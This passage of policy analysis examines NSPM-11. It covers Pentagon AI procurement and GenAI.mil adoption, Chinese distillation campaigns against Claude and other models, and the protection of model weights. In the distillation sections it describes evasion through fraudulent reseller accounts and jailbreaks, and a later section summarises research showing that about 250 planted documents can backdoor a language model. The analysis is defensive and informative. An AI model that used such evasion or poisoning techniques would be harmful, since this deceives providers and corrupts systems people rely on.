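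The Pentagon, the Director of National Intelligence and other agencies with intelligence units had until 3 October 2026 to update how they buy AI so that they can get the best models from several vendors quickly. Trump also ordered increases in computing power, data sharing and skilled staff, reasoning that models are of little use without them.

### Why agencies wait

Much of the wait is for an "authorization to operate", an official's decision that the risks of running a system on a particular network are acceptable. Courtney (2026) reports in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a paper for the Naval Postgraduate School, that getting this authorization routinely takes three to six months or longer in the Army, Navy and Air Force. In January, Hegseth demanded new models within 30 days of public release. In the Army, an approval for the office cloud also does not cover computers in the field.

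A former defense official described the work as "arduous" in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs many of the Pentagon's networks, builds a separate environment for the model. It has to find the computers, keep track of each user's security status and assemble the data the model will use. Meanwhile, the NSA looks for ways an attacker could enter the environment or the model could escape it.

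Classified networks add delays because they are not connected to the internet, so someone has to carry in each new version before anyone can test it there.

The region also needs enough accelerators, the specialized chips that run AI models. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, so one copy needs at least six accelerators with 192 gigabytes of memory each. A busy agency needs many copies. Because a cloud company cannot shift secret work to idle machines elsewhere, as it can with public customers' work, the region needs enough chips of its own for the busiest hour.

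Budgeting is also slow. The Pentagon starts planning each year's budget about two years ahead, so officials may have to find money for a model they hadn't heard of when they wrote the plan.

The delay on classified networks was already shrinking before NSPM-11. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025. About five weeks later, on 15 January, Microsoft (2026) announced that the model was available in its secret and top-secret clouds. It probably helped that Microsoft was adding the model to an existing service, which the Pentagon had authorized for secret work in February 2025, according to Washington Technology's *Microsoft’s Azure OpenAI authorized for all defense operations* (2025). Before analysts can use a model in the cloud, their agency still has to pay for it and approve the software that uses it.

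### Unclassified work on GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for unclassified work, opened on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini as its only model. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced on 9 February that ChatGPT would follow. On 16 June, eleven days after Trump signed NSPM-11, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026) reported that the company expected to launch it there in early July. ChatGPT arrived almost two months later than that.

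ChatGPT arrived on 31 August, nearly seven months after the announcement. Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, joined the same day, although the Pentagon had signed an agreement for it around the time the platform opened. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that both cleared Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's highest security level for sensitive unclassified data.

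The work on GenAI.mil is mostly clerical. OpenAI suggested that staff could use ChatGPT to reconcile supply records, draft transport requirements or plan disaster relief, and officials told Nextgov they did not want the platform's models used in combat. The Air Force Personnel Center told staff in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that with three models they could get "a first, second and third opinion".

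Use of AI grew very quickly, mostly before the memorandum. Emil Michael said the department had just 80,000 AI users in December and that 1.5 million people were using GenAI.mil by mid-June (DefenseScoop, 2026). The platform had passed one million users by February (Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*). It had almost 1.7 million by 2 July (Kelley's *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, 2026), and Fortune (2026) gave the same 1.7 million figure on 1 September, in a workforce of about 3 million. Almost 90% of the growth between December and September therefore came before the end of the week after Trump signed.

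These figures are weak evidence of how much people rely on the platform. The Pentagon's AI office, CDAO (2026), counts people who "have used" it, which would include someone who tried it once. By 1 May, 1.3 million people had sent "tens of millions" of prompts. Even if that meant 100 million, each person would have sent an average of about 77 in almost five months, or fewer than four a week. That is a respectable start for an office tool but far from the "AI-first" force Hegseth wants.

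### Classified networks and the order on buying

In summer 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI worth up to $200 million each, though it may have spent much less. On 1 May 2026 it announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its secret and top-secret networks: SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

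It was unclear how many of the eight companies could start work immediately. DefenseScoop asked whether all of them already had authorization for classified networks, but the Pentagon did not reply (*DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, 2026). In a letter dated 2 July, Senator Warren complained that the Pentagon had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails" (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

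These agreements came five weeks before Trump signed the memorandum, so it cannot have caused them, and the White House fact sheet lists them among his earlier actions. The launch of ChatGPT came after the memorandum, but work on it had begun in February. In its announcement, the Department of War credited the 2025 AI Action Plan and did not mention NSPM-11. The memorandum may have pressured officials to finish, though the missed July date suggests that any pressure had a limited effect.

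Section 4(a) probably matters more outside the Pentagon, because Hegseth's January strategy already covered his own department but did not bind the CIA, the FBI or the Department of Energy. No agency appears to have announced the result of its review by early December. The most closely related public change is the Pentagon's October templates for language-model contracts, which carry out a different order.

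One weakness of the order is that Trump asked for a review of "procurement processes" when much of the delay comes from security authorization. An agency could sign a contract for a model in a week and still wait six months to use it. Courtney thinks Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board will not solve this, because it deals with obstacles one at a time after they appear. He proposes a standing certification that would let one service accept a model another has approved. This seems the more promising reform, provided officials still check how each service intends to use the model.

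### Computing power and the Genesis Mission

In section 4(b), Trump gave his science adviser and the budget director until 3 September to write a roadmap for getting every national security agency adequate computing power. The roadmap should include new high-security computing centers and an "AI test range", presumably a place where agencies can try AI on realistic missions before relying on it.

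Parts of this were already under way. In January, Hegseth had promised "substantial resources" for computing and said the Pentagon would work with other agencies on standards for secure data centers. In the defense law of December 2025, Congress had also told the Pentagon to set up AI "sandboxes", isolated environments for experiments. Trump's main addition is to plan for all the agencies together. A shared plan could help a small intelligence office that cannot afford its own accelerators. But a large computing center usually takes years to build, and Congress would have to pay for it. The roadmap could do little to ease the 2026 chip shortage.

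The Department of Energy may offer a quicker source of computing power. It already runs some of the world's fastest supercomputers, and its laboratories design nuclear weapons, so it has secure buildings and staff with clearances. In section 4(d), Trump told the Secretary of Energy to develop national security uses of AI through the Genesis Mission, which he had launched in November 2025 to bring the department's computers, scientific data and AI models together on one platform. The section sets no deadline and lists no projects. Hegseth had already committed the Pentagon to supporting and using the platform. Military work on the department's computers would leave less time for scientists to use them.

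### Sharing data and models

Section 4(f) also required the Pentagon, the Director of National Intelligence, the Department of Energy and the NSA to start joint exchanges of data and models by 3 October. The exchanges are to work across "enclaves", the separately secured parts of government networks. For example, if the Air Force has a model that predicts when aircraft engines will fail, the Navy should be able to find it and adapt it for its ships' turbines.

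Courtney uses almost the same example, but in it the Navy would test the model from the beginning, with no duty even to read the Air Force's results. The Navy would also need to retrain the model on its own data, and if the two services label their data differently, someone would have to convert it first. An exchange makes models easier to find and copy, but agencies also need common labels and some willingness to trust each other's tests.

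Licenses are another obstacle, because a commercial vendor may have sold its model to only one agency. The exchanges will therefore probably work best for government-owned and open-weight models.

In January, Hegseth had given the armed forces 30 days to hand over catalogs of their data. Anyone who refused a data request from the Pentagon's AI office had to justify the refusal within seven days. Section 4(f) extends data sharing beyond the Pentagon. Sharing is harder there because intelligence agencies limit who sees their data to protect their sources.

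Classification also keeps data apart, and the Pentagon plans to use AI there too. On 5 October, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot of an Air Force system called ACME, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). A small deployment is to begin within six months. If it succeeds, ACME will become the department's single reference for "original" classification decisions, which first set how secret a piece of information is. Until now, only specially designated officials have made these decisions. They often classify too much, and the department has a paper backlog of about 140 million pages.

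Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security told DefenseScoop that automation could reduce mistakes and speed up sharing with allies. But it could also make mistakes faster, and an adversary could piece together a secret from many individually harmless documents. That risk is hard to test for in a small pilot because it grows with the number of documents released. Feinberg issued his order two days after the October deadlines, but this timing is weak evidence that NSPM-11 prompted the pilot, because the Air Force system already existed and a public notice in August had asked companies for ideas.

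### Hiring, the reserve and training

Section 5(a) directs agencies to use special hiring and pay authorities, which let them skip parts of the normal hiring process and offer higher salaries. It sets no deadline or target. For the Pentagon, it repeats Hegseth's January order, which required every part of the department to send the under secretary for personnel a hiring plan by 10 March. Earlier in the year, the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation found that the Pentagon was neglecting AI hiring in its rush to adopt the technology, and the group's president, Brad Carson, praised NSPM-11's attention to technical talent (Rocco). Faster hiring will help, but AI companies can still pay a leading researcher several times what the government can.

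The reserve of outside experts in section 5(b) avoids that problem, because its members would keep their jobs and help when needed. The government's personnel office had until 3 October to start setting it up. Most people who understand frontier models well work for the companies that sell them, so officials will need strict rules on conflicts of interest. An OpenAI engineer could be very useful after a cyberattack but should not help an agency choose between ChatGPT and Gemini. Members will also need security clearances before a crisis, since a clearance can take months.

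Under section 5(c), the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence had until 3 October to create an AI curriculum. It has to cover what frontier models can and cannot do, and how to use them "in accordance with applicable guidance". The main guidance, the policy on AI in national security systems, was due in September and does not appear to have come out, which makes the last part harder to teach. Some training was already under way in July, when a captain from the Pentagon's AI office was teaching sailors in Hawaii to build AI agents.

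Software developers have more specific instructions. The Pentagon's procedures for AI-assisted software, in force since 8 September, encourage developers to use AI but treat the code it writes as "unverified input" (Harper). Such code goes through the same reviews as code that people write, and a person must approve any change that affects security or safety. Developers may not put non-public code into AI services that the Pentagon has not approved. They must also record which models and versions they used, so that a team can find the code a model wrote if that model proves prone to a particular kind of error. These rules are sensible, but they limit how much time AI can save, because a model may write code much faster than people can review it.

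### Whether several vendors reduce dependence

The best argument for using several vendors is the Pentagon's experience of relying heavily on Anthropic. When Hegseth broke with the company in February, it was the only one of those first chosen for GenAI.mil whose models were built into the Pentagon's classified work, according to DefenseScoop, although OpenAI's models were already available in Microsoft's classified clouds. Officials were still moving the last of that work to other models in September. They could probably have switched much faster if they had already been using a second model for the same tasks. Michael told CNBC in May that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner".

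Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser now at CSET, sees another benefit in having several models. People who ask them the same question see that the answers differ, and learn not to trust any of them too much. Comparing answers may teach them more than a course would.

But every model needs authorization. Suppose four vendors each release a new model every four months, and one team takes three months to authorize each model. The Pentagon would then have twelve models a year to authorize and would need three teams working all year, or nine if the Army, Navy and Air Force each repeated the work. Each model that an agency keeps ready on a classified network also takes up scarce accelerators, even when few people use it.

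Then agencies have to connect the models to their tools. A targeting or logistics program may depend on how one model formats its answers, and a replacement can break the program in ways that agencies can find only by testing. Hegseth has ordered program managers to insist on modular designs, so that another company can replace a component without the original contractor's help. This is the right approach for new programs, but rebuilding old ones costs money.

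The Pentagon also has fewer choices than the number of vendors suggests. Of the eight companies in the May agreements, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's xAI are the established developers of frontier models. Reflection is a startup that works on open-weight models. Nvidia is mainly a chip company, and Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle mainly provide the computers. Anthropic is excluded. That leaves about three independent sources of frontier models, and two models hosted in the same company's cloud could still fail at the same time.

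Having several vendors reduces dependence only if the alternatives are already running and staff have practiced switching. A signed agreement won't help during an operation if the model still needs six months of security work. The second working model on a network adds the most protection, while a fourth or fifth adds much less and takes nearly as much work to authorize. Agencies would probably do better to keep two or three in full use and approve new ones faster when the best model changes.

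## By October: protecting American models from distillation

Better models give American agencies an advantage only while other countries lack them. In section 4(c) of NSPM-11, Trump gave officials until 3 October 2026 to form partnerships with AI companies to protect the companies' models, and specifically mentioned the threat of "malicious distillation attacks".

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The policy concerns companies that distill a competitor's model without permission.

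### From matching probabilities to collecting answers

A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then choosing one. In the classic distillation method, which Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google popularized in 2015, the developer has both models and can see all of the teacher's probabilities.

1. Both models read the same text and give their probabilities for the next token.
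2. The developer calculates a "loss", a number that measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's.
3. The developer adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss, then repeats the process over a very large amount of text.

For one token, the loss is

L = Σ p(w) × ln[p(w) / q(w)]

where p(w) is the teacher's probability for token w, q(w) is the student's, and the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. The loss is zero when the two sets of probabilities match.

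Suppose the text is "Take the tablets with". The teacher gives "food" 0.6, "water" 0.3 and "milk" 0.1, and the student gives them 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The loss is 0.6 ln(1.5) + 0.3 ln(1.5) + 0.1 ln(0.25), or about 0.23. Training on this one example raises the student's probabilities for "food" and "water" and lowers its probability for "milk". Developers often divide both models' raw scores by a number greater than 1, the "temperature", before computing the probabilities, so that unlikely tokens count for more.

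An outsider who uses a model through its public interface usually sees only the tokens it outputs. The outsider can still send many prompts, throw out the bad answers and train a student to predict the rest. The loss for each token is −ln q(w), where w is the token the teacher wrote. If the teacher wrote "food", the loss in the example is −ln(0.4), or about 0.92, and the student learns nothing about "water" from that answer. The student would learn about "water" over many answers, because the teacher writes it about three times in ten, but this takes much more data.

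Final answers also leave out the teacher's reasoning, so distillers try to collect it. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek gave Claude finished responses and asked it to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have produced them. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a rubric. A developer can use such grades for reinforcement learning, in which the student model tries many answers and learns from their scores without having to copy the teacher's wording.

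### What a student picks up

Style, formatting and ways of working through a problem transfer well, because nearly every answer shows them. DeepSeek showed this openly in 2025 by training small open-weight models on about 800,000 examples prepared with its own R1 model, which made them much better at mathematics. Piyush Sharma, who runs the AI security company Tuskira, says the same applies to finding weaknesses in software, because copying how a model analyzes them also copies its ability to find them (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*).

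Distillation transfers broad knowledge poorly. A student model learns only the facts that appear in the answers it trains on, and it may learn to sound confident about subjects those answers barely cover. Distillation also requires a capable model to start from, and training that model takes chips and a great deal of ordinary text.

Safeguards may not transfer either. A distiller wants useful answers, so the training data contains few examples of a model refusing dangerous requests. Anthropic argues that distilled models are therefore a security risk, especially if the developer publishes the weights. This is plausible, but the risk depends on whether the developer adds its own safeguards afterward.

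### Why an attack looks like ordinary use

Anthropic's example of a typical prompt tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. Any business might send that, but the company says such prompts become suspicious when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China, so Chinese laboratories buy access from resellers, who run networks of fraudulent accounts and replace each account that Anthropic bans. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' prompts with requests from unrelated customers. Distillers can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model, in which case the developer sees only genuine users' questions. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated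 distillation attacks*, considers this harder to stop than direct querying.

### The reported campaigns

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. In February 2026, it accused three Chinese laboratories of using a combined total of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a June letter to senators, it accused a fourth company, Alibaba, of using almost 25,000 more, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* (2026).

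| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Software engineering and multistep tasks |

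Anthropic says it identified the first three with "high confidence" from internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. This is strong circumstantial evidence, but Anthropic described its records without publishing them. It also has a commercial interest in discrediting cheaper competitors.

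Other American developers made similar accusations in February. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, and Google reported an attack on Gemini involving 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare. Alibaba had no comment on Anthropic's letter.

### How much text one campaign could yield

According to Euronext, the Alibaba campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June, a period of 45 days. Its 28.8 million exchanges over 25,000 accounts average about 26 per account per day. A programmer who uses Claude all day could easily send more than that, which helps explain why the accounts were hard to spot individually.

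Anthropic did not report how much text Alibaba obtained. If each exchange produced an answer of 1,000 tokens, or about 750 words, which seems reasonable for coding, the campaign would have yielded about 29 billion tokens. The total would be about 9 billion with answers of 300 tokens and about 86 billion with answers of 3,000. Repeated and failed answers would reduce the usable amount, perhaps by half.

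This is small compared with the text a laboratory uses to train a model from scratch. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 500 times the middle estimate. But it is very large for the later stage of training, when a developer teaches an existing model to follow instructions and solve problems. Even half of the 28.8 million exchanges would be 18 times the number of examples DeepSeek used for its small models.

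It would also have been cheap. At an assumed $15 per million output tokens, the middle estimate comes to about $430,000, plus the cost of the prompts. Hiring programmers to write equivalent solutions would cost far more.

### The White House accusation of April 2026

The White House made countering distillation government policy on 23 April, six weeks before NSPM-11. In a memorandum, NSTM-4, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models (PBS (2026)). He said they avoided detection with proxy accounts and used "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's restrictions, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

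Kratsios promised to share information with American companies, coordinate their defenses and develop best practices, as Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains. He also said the government would explore ways to hold those responsible accountable, but the memorandum imposed no sanctions. It came three weeks before a planned summit between Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping, which may have been a reason for restraint.

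He also conceded that distilled models do not reproduce the full capabilities of the originals (Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026)). Lawfare doubted that the plan would deter Chinese laboratories. If Anthropic is right about Alibaba, the plan did not deter that company, whose campaign began the day before the memorandum and continued for six weeks after it.

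### What section 4(c) provides

Section 4(c) orders the Secretaries of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA Director to "develop partnerships with willing private-sector companies" to help secure the country's "most cutting-edge AI technologies". They are to do this partly through the NSA's AI Security Center. They must also consult the science adviser and, when feasible, avoid duplicating one another's contacts with companies.

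The agencies have to offer partnerships, which companies can decline. Trump lists several things a partnership "may include". Sharing threat intelligence is the most useful of these against distillation, while the others, such as vetting staff and securing data centers, mostly concern the theft of weights and similar threats. The public text names no country, does not define "malicious", and creates no penalty for distillers.

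Suppose a distiller splits its prompts among Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. Each company sees only part of the campaign and may mistake the distiller for a busy customer. The NSA could compare suspicious accounts from all three companies and add what it knows from foreign intelligence, such as who controls a reseller. In its June letter, Anthropic asked the administration to clarify antitrust rules so that AI companies could exchange more information directly. Section 4(c) does not clarify those rules, but a government agency that collects reports from each company could partly substitute for direct exchange.

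Companies have reason to hesitate before giving account records to an intelligence agency. Resellers mix distillers' requests with other people's, so the records may include innocent users' data. Anthropic had an additional problem because the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, had declared its products a supply-chain risk. However, section 4(c) does not exclude Anthropic, and section 3(b) allows waivers for threat intelligence sharing. Excluding Anthropic would be self-defeating because it has the most detailed public evidence.

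### Intelligence on foreign AI

In section 4(e), Trump orders the Director of National Intelligence to prioritize collecting and analyzing information about foreign AI that threatens American national security, economic security or competitiveness. The order covers the "technology stack", from chips and data centers to models and applications, as well as foreign governments' AI policies. The Secretary of State must develop a strategy for working with allies and sharing the findings where appropriate. Neither task has a deadline, and section 4(e) does not mention distillation.

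The two sections still complement each other. An American company can see suspicious prompts arrive, but it can't see how the answers are used afterward. Showing that a laboratory trained a particular model on those answers requires information from the laboratory, its suppliers or its staff.

On 22 July Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to develop its Kimi K3. Johnson reports that Kratsios described an internal Moonshot platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. Kratsios did not explain how the government knew, and Moonshot did not reply before Johnson's article appeared. The government may have learned this through intelligence collection, though American companies could have inferred some of it from their own traffic.

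Combining the two sections creates a risk because intelligence about a Chinese laboratory's training methods would also be valuable to its American competitors. Officials who share it under section 4(c) need to separate warnings about an attack from commercial secrets, but the public text has no rule for doing so.

### The September advisory and China's reply

On 8 September, 25 days before the deadline for partnerships, the NSA published an advisory with the FBI and CISA, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). In it, the agencies share threat intelligence of the kind section 4(c) describes. But they often issue such warnings, so its publication is weak evidence of NSPM-11's influence.

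The agencies named the four companies Anthropic had accused, along with StepFun and Z.AI. They said the six had taken "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" from American models since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge.

Some of the details are less convincing. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the models they list include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, well after the first versions of R1 and V3. The agencies may have meant later versions, but then their dates are wrong. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone may adapt.

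China's Commerce Ministry rejected the advisory the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that a spokesperson called the accusations groundless and said distillation is a common, neutral technique that American companies also use. The spokesperson threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai attributes the American campaign to unease about China's progress, especially with open-source models.

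The charge of a double standard has some merit. American developers trained their models on huge amounts of other people's writing, mostly without consent or payment, and Johnson notes that several lawsuits over this are ongoing. But the ministry did not address the fraudulent accounts in its reply. Even if distillation is a normal technique, that does not give a company the right to obtain the data under false names.

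### Company defenses

Anthropic has built software that looks for distillation patterns and for groups of accounts acting together. It has tightened identity checks on the educational, research and startup accounts that resellers most often exploit. It also shares technical clues with other laboratories and cloud companies.

As a more aggressive defense, the NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to "subtly alter" their responses to suspected distillers, making the answers less useful for training. This could work well because distillers may train on slightly worse answers for weeks, whereas they respond to an obvious refusal by opening another account. However, the agencies warn that distillers already check the quality of answers for signs of this.

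A legitimate customer mistaken for a distiller would get worse answers without knowing why. For example, an agency testing a model before buying it might send thousands of similar prompts, just as a distiller would. Secretly altering the model's answers would spoil the test and, if people depended on the system for a mission, could also conflict with the vendor-control clause in section 2(c). Vendors can avoid this by exempting known government accounts.

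### Sanctions and bills

Existing export rules are poorly suited to distillation. Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, told Fortune (2026) that querying a model through its interface "is not exporting the model". A foreign customer receives the model's answers, but the weights stay in the United States.

The government can still restrict a company by putting it on the Entity List, which limits what American firms may sell to it. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. On 8 June, two days before Anthropic's letter, the Pentagon put Alibaba on its list of Chinese military companies, which concerns alleged military ties rather than distillation. Alibaba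 sued to get off the list.

Several members of Congress want penalties aimed at distillation itself. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would require the government to assess attacks, publish a list of those responsible and authorize sanctions against them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April, a week after it was introduced. In June, Senators Bill Hagerty and Andy Kim planned a similar amendment to the annual defense bill. Congress had still not passed the act in mid-November, when Hansen (2026) urged lawmakers to do so in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

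A milder bipartisan bill that appeared in October would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidance on countering these attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). The guidance would help smaller developers, which cannot build detection systems like Anthropic's, but it would not make an attack riskier for the company behind it.

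### How much Chinese progress depends on distillation

The American agencies' September advisory makes the strongest claim, calling distillation the "core" of the six companies' development strategy. Anthropic says more cautiously that the companies' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on American models. It adds that their success is therefore poor evidence that US export controls on chips have failed. Anthropic supports those controls, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

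Anthropic's claim is easier to defend than the agencies'. The estimate for Alibaba shows that a campaign can supply a large share of the examples for the last stage of training, but only a tiny fraction of the text for the first. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters (weights), and training a model that large normally takes months. Fable was still new when Kratsios made his accusation in July, so Moonshot had probably done most of the work before it could have used Fable's answers. Those answers may still have improved K3 considerably at the end of training.

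The reported numbers also do not show that distillation was the core of DeepSeek's work. The agencies describe the company's campaign at greatest length, but it accounts for less than 1% of the exchanges that Anthropic reported in February. DeepSeek could have taken more from OpenAI or through undetected accounts, and a few well-chosen reasoning examples can be more useful than millions of routine ones.

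A better test is whether Chinese laboratories slow down when American companies improve their defenses. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) offers some early evidence. Z.AI planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November but had not done so by November 26. An unnamed source partly blamed increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. The source expected new American limits on remote computing, a separate policy, to cause further delay.

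A single anonymous account of one delayed model is weak evidence, and AI companies often miss release dates for ordinary reasons. That same week, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models about three or four times as large. If that is true, better defenses may slow Chinese laboratories but not stop them, because they can also make progress through their own engineering.

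## By October: securing and testing models and data centers

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the model itself, without having to rebuild it from its answers as a distiller does, and can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Three of the orders in NSPM-11 that fell due on 3 October 2026 deal with theft and similar dangers. Trump told officials to form security partnerships with AI companies (section 4(c)), write a strategy on AI risk (5(e)) and standardize the testing of AI (5(f)). Agencies do not appear to have published the strategy or the testing methods by early December.

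### Theft, tampering and attack

In section 6, Trump defines AI security as protecting the "confidentiality, integrity, and availability" of AI systems, from design through deployment.

Confidentiality fails when someone steals the weights. An attacker can break into the developer's network, exploit a flaw in the software that runs the model, or recruit an employee. Insiders need less skill because they already have access. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI supercomputers. Prosecutors said he had pasted the material into a notes app on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Model weights are much harder to take this way because the files are so large.

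An attacker can compromise a model's integrity by altering the model or its training data. Documents planted in the training data can create a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a certain phrase appears. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 such documents were enough, whether the model had 600 million parameters or 13 billion. The larger model had trained on over 20 times as much text, so the additional clean data did not prevent the attack. Their backdoor only made models write gibberish, and a more harmful one may be harder to plant. An attacker could also tamper with an update on its way to an agency, though a hash check should catch that.

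Availability fails when the model stops running. A data center needs electricity, cooling and a network connection, and an attacker can cut off any of these without tampering with the model. A large power transformer can take years to replace. The government can also cause an outage. Parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 during an export-control dispute between the company and the administration, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

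### What stopping a state would take

In 2024 the research organization RAND published a scale of five security levels for model weights, each defined by the strongest attacker that the defenses should probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | Days of work, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional hacker looking for an easy target | Weeks, up to $10,000 |
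| 3 | A criminal group or an insider | About 10 people for months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's intelligence service, in a routine operation | About 100 people for a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | One of the most capable states, in a top-priority operation | About 1,000 people for years, up to $1 billion |

A developer can do much of the work for the middle levels with known methods, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access, watching for suspicious behavior by staff and paying outsiders to try to break in. For the highest level, RAND recommended completely isolated networks, hardware that processes requests without exposing the weights, and physical limits on how fast data can leave the building.

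The last of these works because model weights are large and text is small. Suppose the weights take up 1,000 gigabytes. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, a thief could copy them in a little over two hours. If the hardware allowed only one megabit per second, copying would take about 93 days, giving guards a good chance of noticing. That slower connection could still carry about 31,000 tokens of text per second, enough for some 600 people to receive answers at once. This would suit a classified site, but not a company with millions of customers.

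Developers publish little about the security level they have reached. In May 2025 Anthropic described more than 100 security controls, including limits on outgoing data, that put it at roughly level 3. It said the controls should stop criminal groups and many insiders, but not a state program aimed specifically at the company. Anthropic's models have since become much more valuable to a foreign government. No leading developer appears to have shown publicly that it could withstand a level 5 operation. The NSA said on 8 December that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" AI labs' "models, research, and people" (Lotz 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*).

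### The help section 4(c) offers

Besides threat intelligence, Trump lists several kinds of help that "willing" companies may receive.

In a joint red-team exercise, government hackers might try to steal a dummy file stored with a developer's model weights. Developers already hire private firms for this, but the NSA knows much more about how foreign intelligence services break in. But the company has to show an intelligence agency where its defenses are weak. The NSA also spies on foreign networks, so it may want to keep some flaws secret and use them. The government has a standing process for deciding when to disclose a flaw, and section 4(c) contains no further promise to companies.

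Help with vetting staff could be more valuable, because a company can check a job applicant's criminal record but not what an intelligence agency knows about the applicant's contacts. It is also more delicate, because many leading AI researchers come from abroad, including from China, and federal law limits how employers can use citizenship or national origin in hiring. If the government quietly advised against an applicant, that person might never learn why or get a chance to correct a mistake.

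Trump also offers joint research that companies "cannot undertake alone". A likely subject is how to detect hidden components in imported chips and network equipment, since the best examples of such tampering are probably classified. The help for data centers covers physical and cyber security. Companies may also get technical support like the kind the NSA already gives defense contractors, which includes free services such as blocking connections to known malicious sites.

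Some cooperation between the government and AI companies predates the memorandum. Small Wars Journal describes an arrangement between the NSA and Anthropic under which AI specialists with security clearances help test and harden commercial models. It expects section 4(c) to extend this approach to other agencies. The NSA's December statement confirms that the agency is working with AI companies, but does not name them or say what help it has given.

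The NSA issued the statement to answer reports that it was holding the companies back. Reuters had reported that AI laboratories paused research on cryptography, the mathematics of codes, under pressure from the agency. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compares the effort to "a secret regulatory regime". According to *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026), a Reuters story carried in The Straits Times, the agency was considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive AI work on cryptography, limit customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption with commercial models, and give the agency the first look at any significant finding. The NSA denied that it was slowing down technology.

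The danger is real, because a model that broke a common form of encryption could expose banks and military networks before anyone could replace the encryption. But the NSA both protects and breaks codes, so if it sees every discovery first, it will sometimes have a reason to delay the repair. The reports also make it less convincing to call the partnerships "willing," since a company may find it hard to refuse help from an agency that is considering restrictions on its research.

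### The risk strategy and baseline practices

The joint strategy under section 5(e) must come with baseline security practices for the national security enterprise. Trump's stated aim of protecting "America's most critical AI systems" is wider, because many of those systems belong to companies that would have to follow the practices only if a contract required it.

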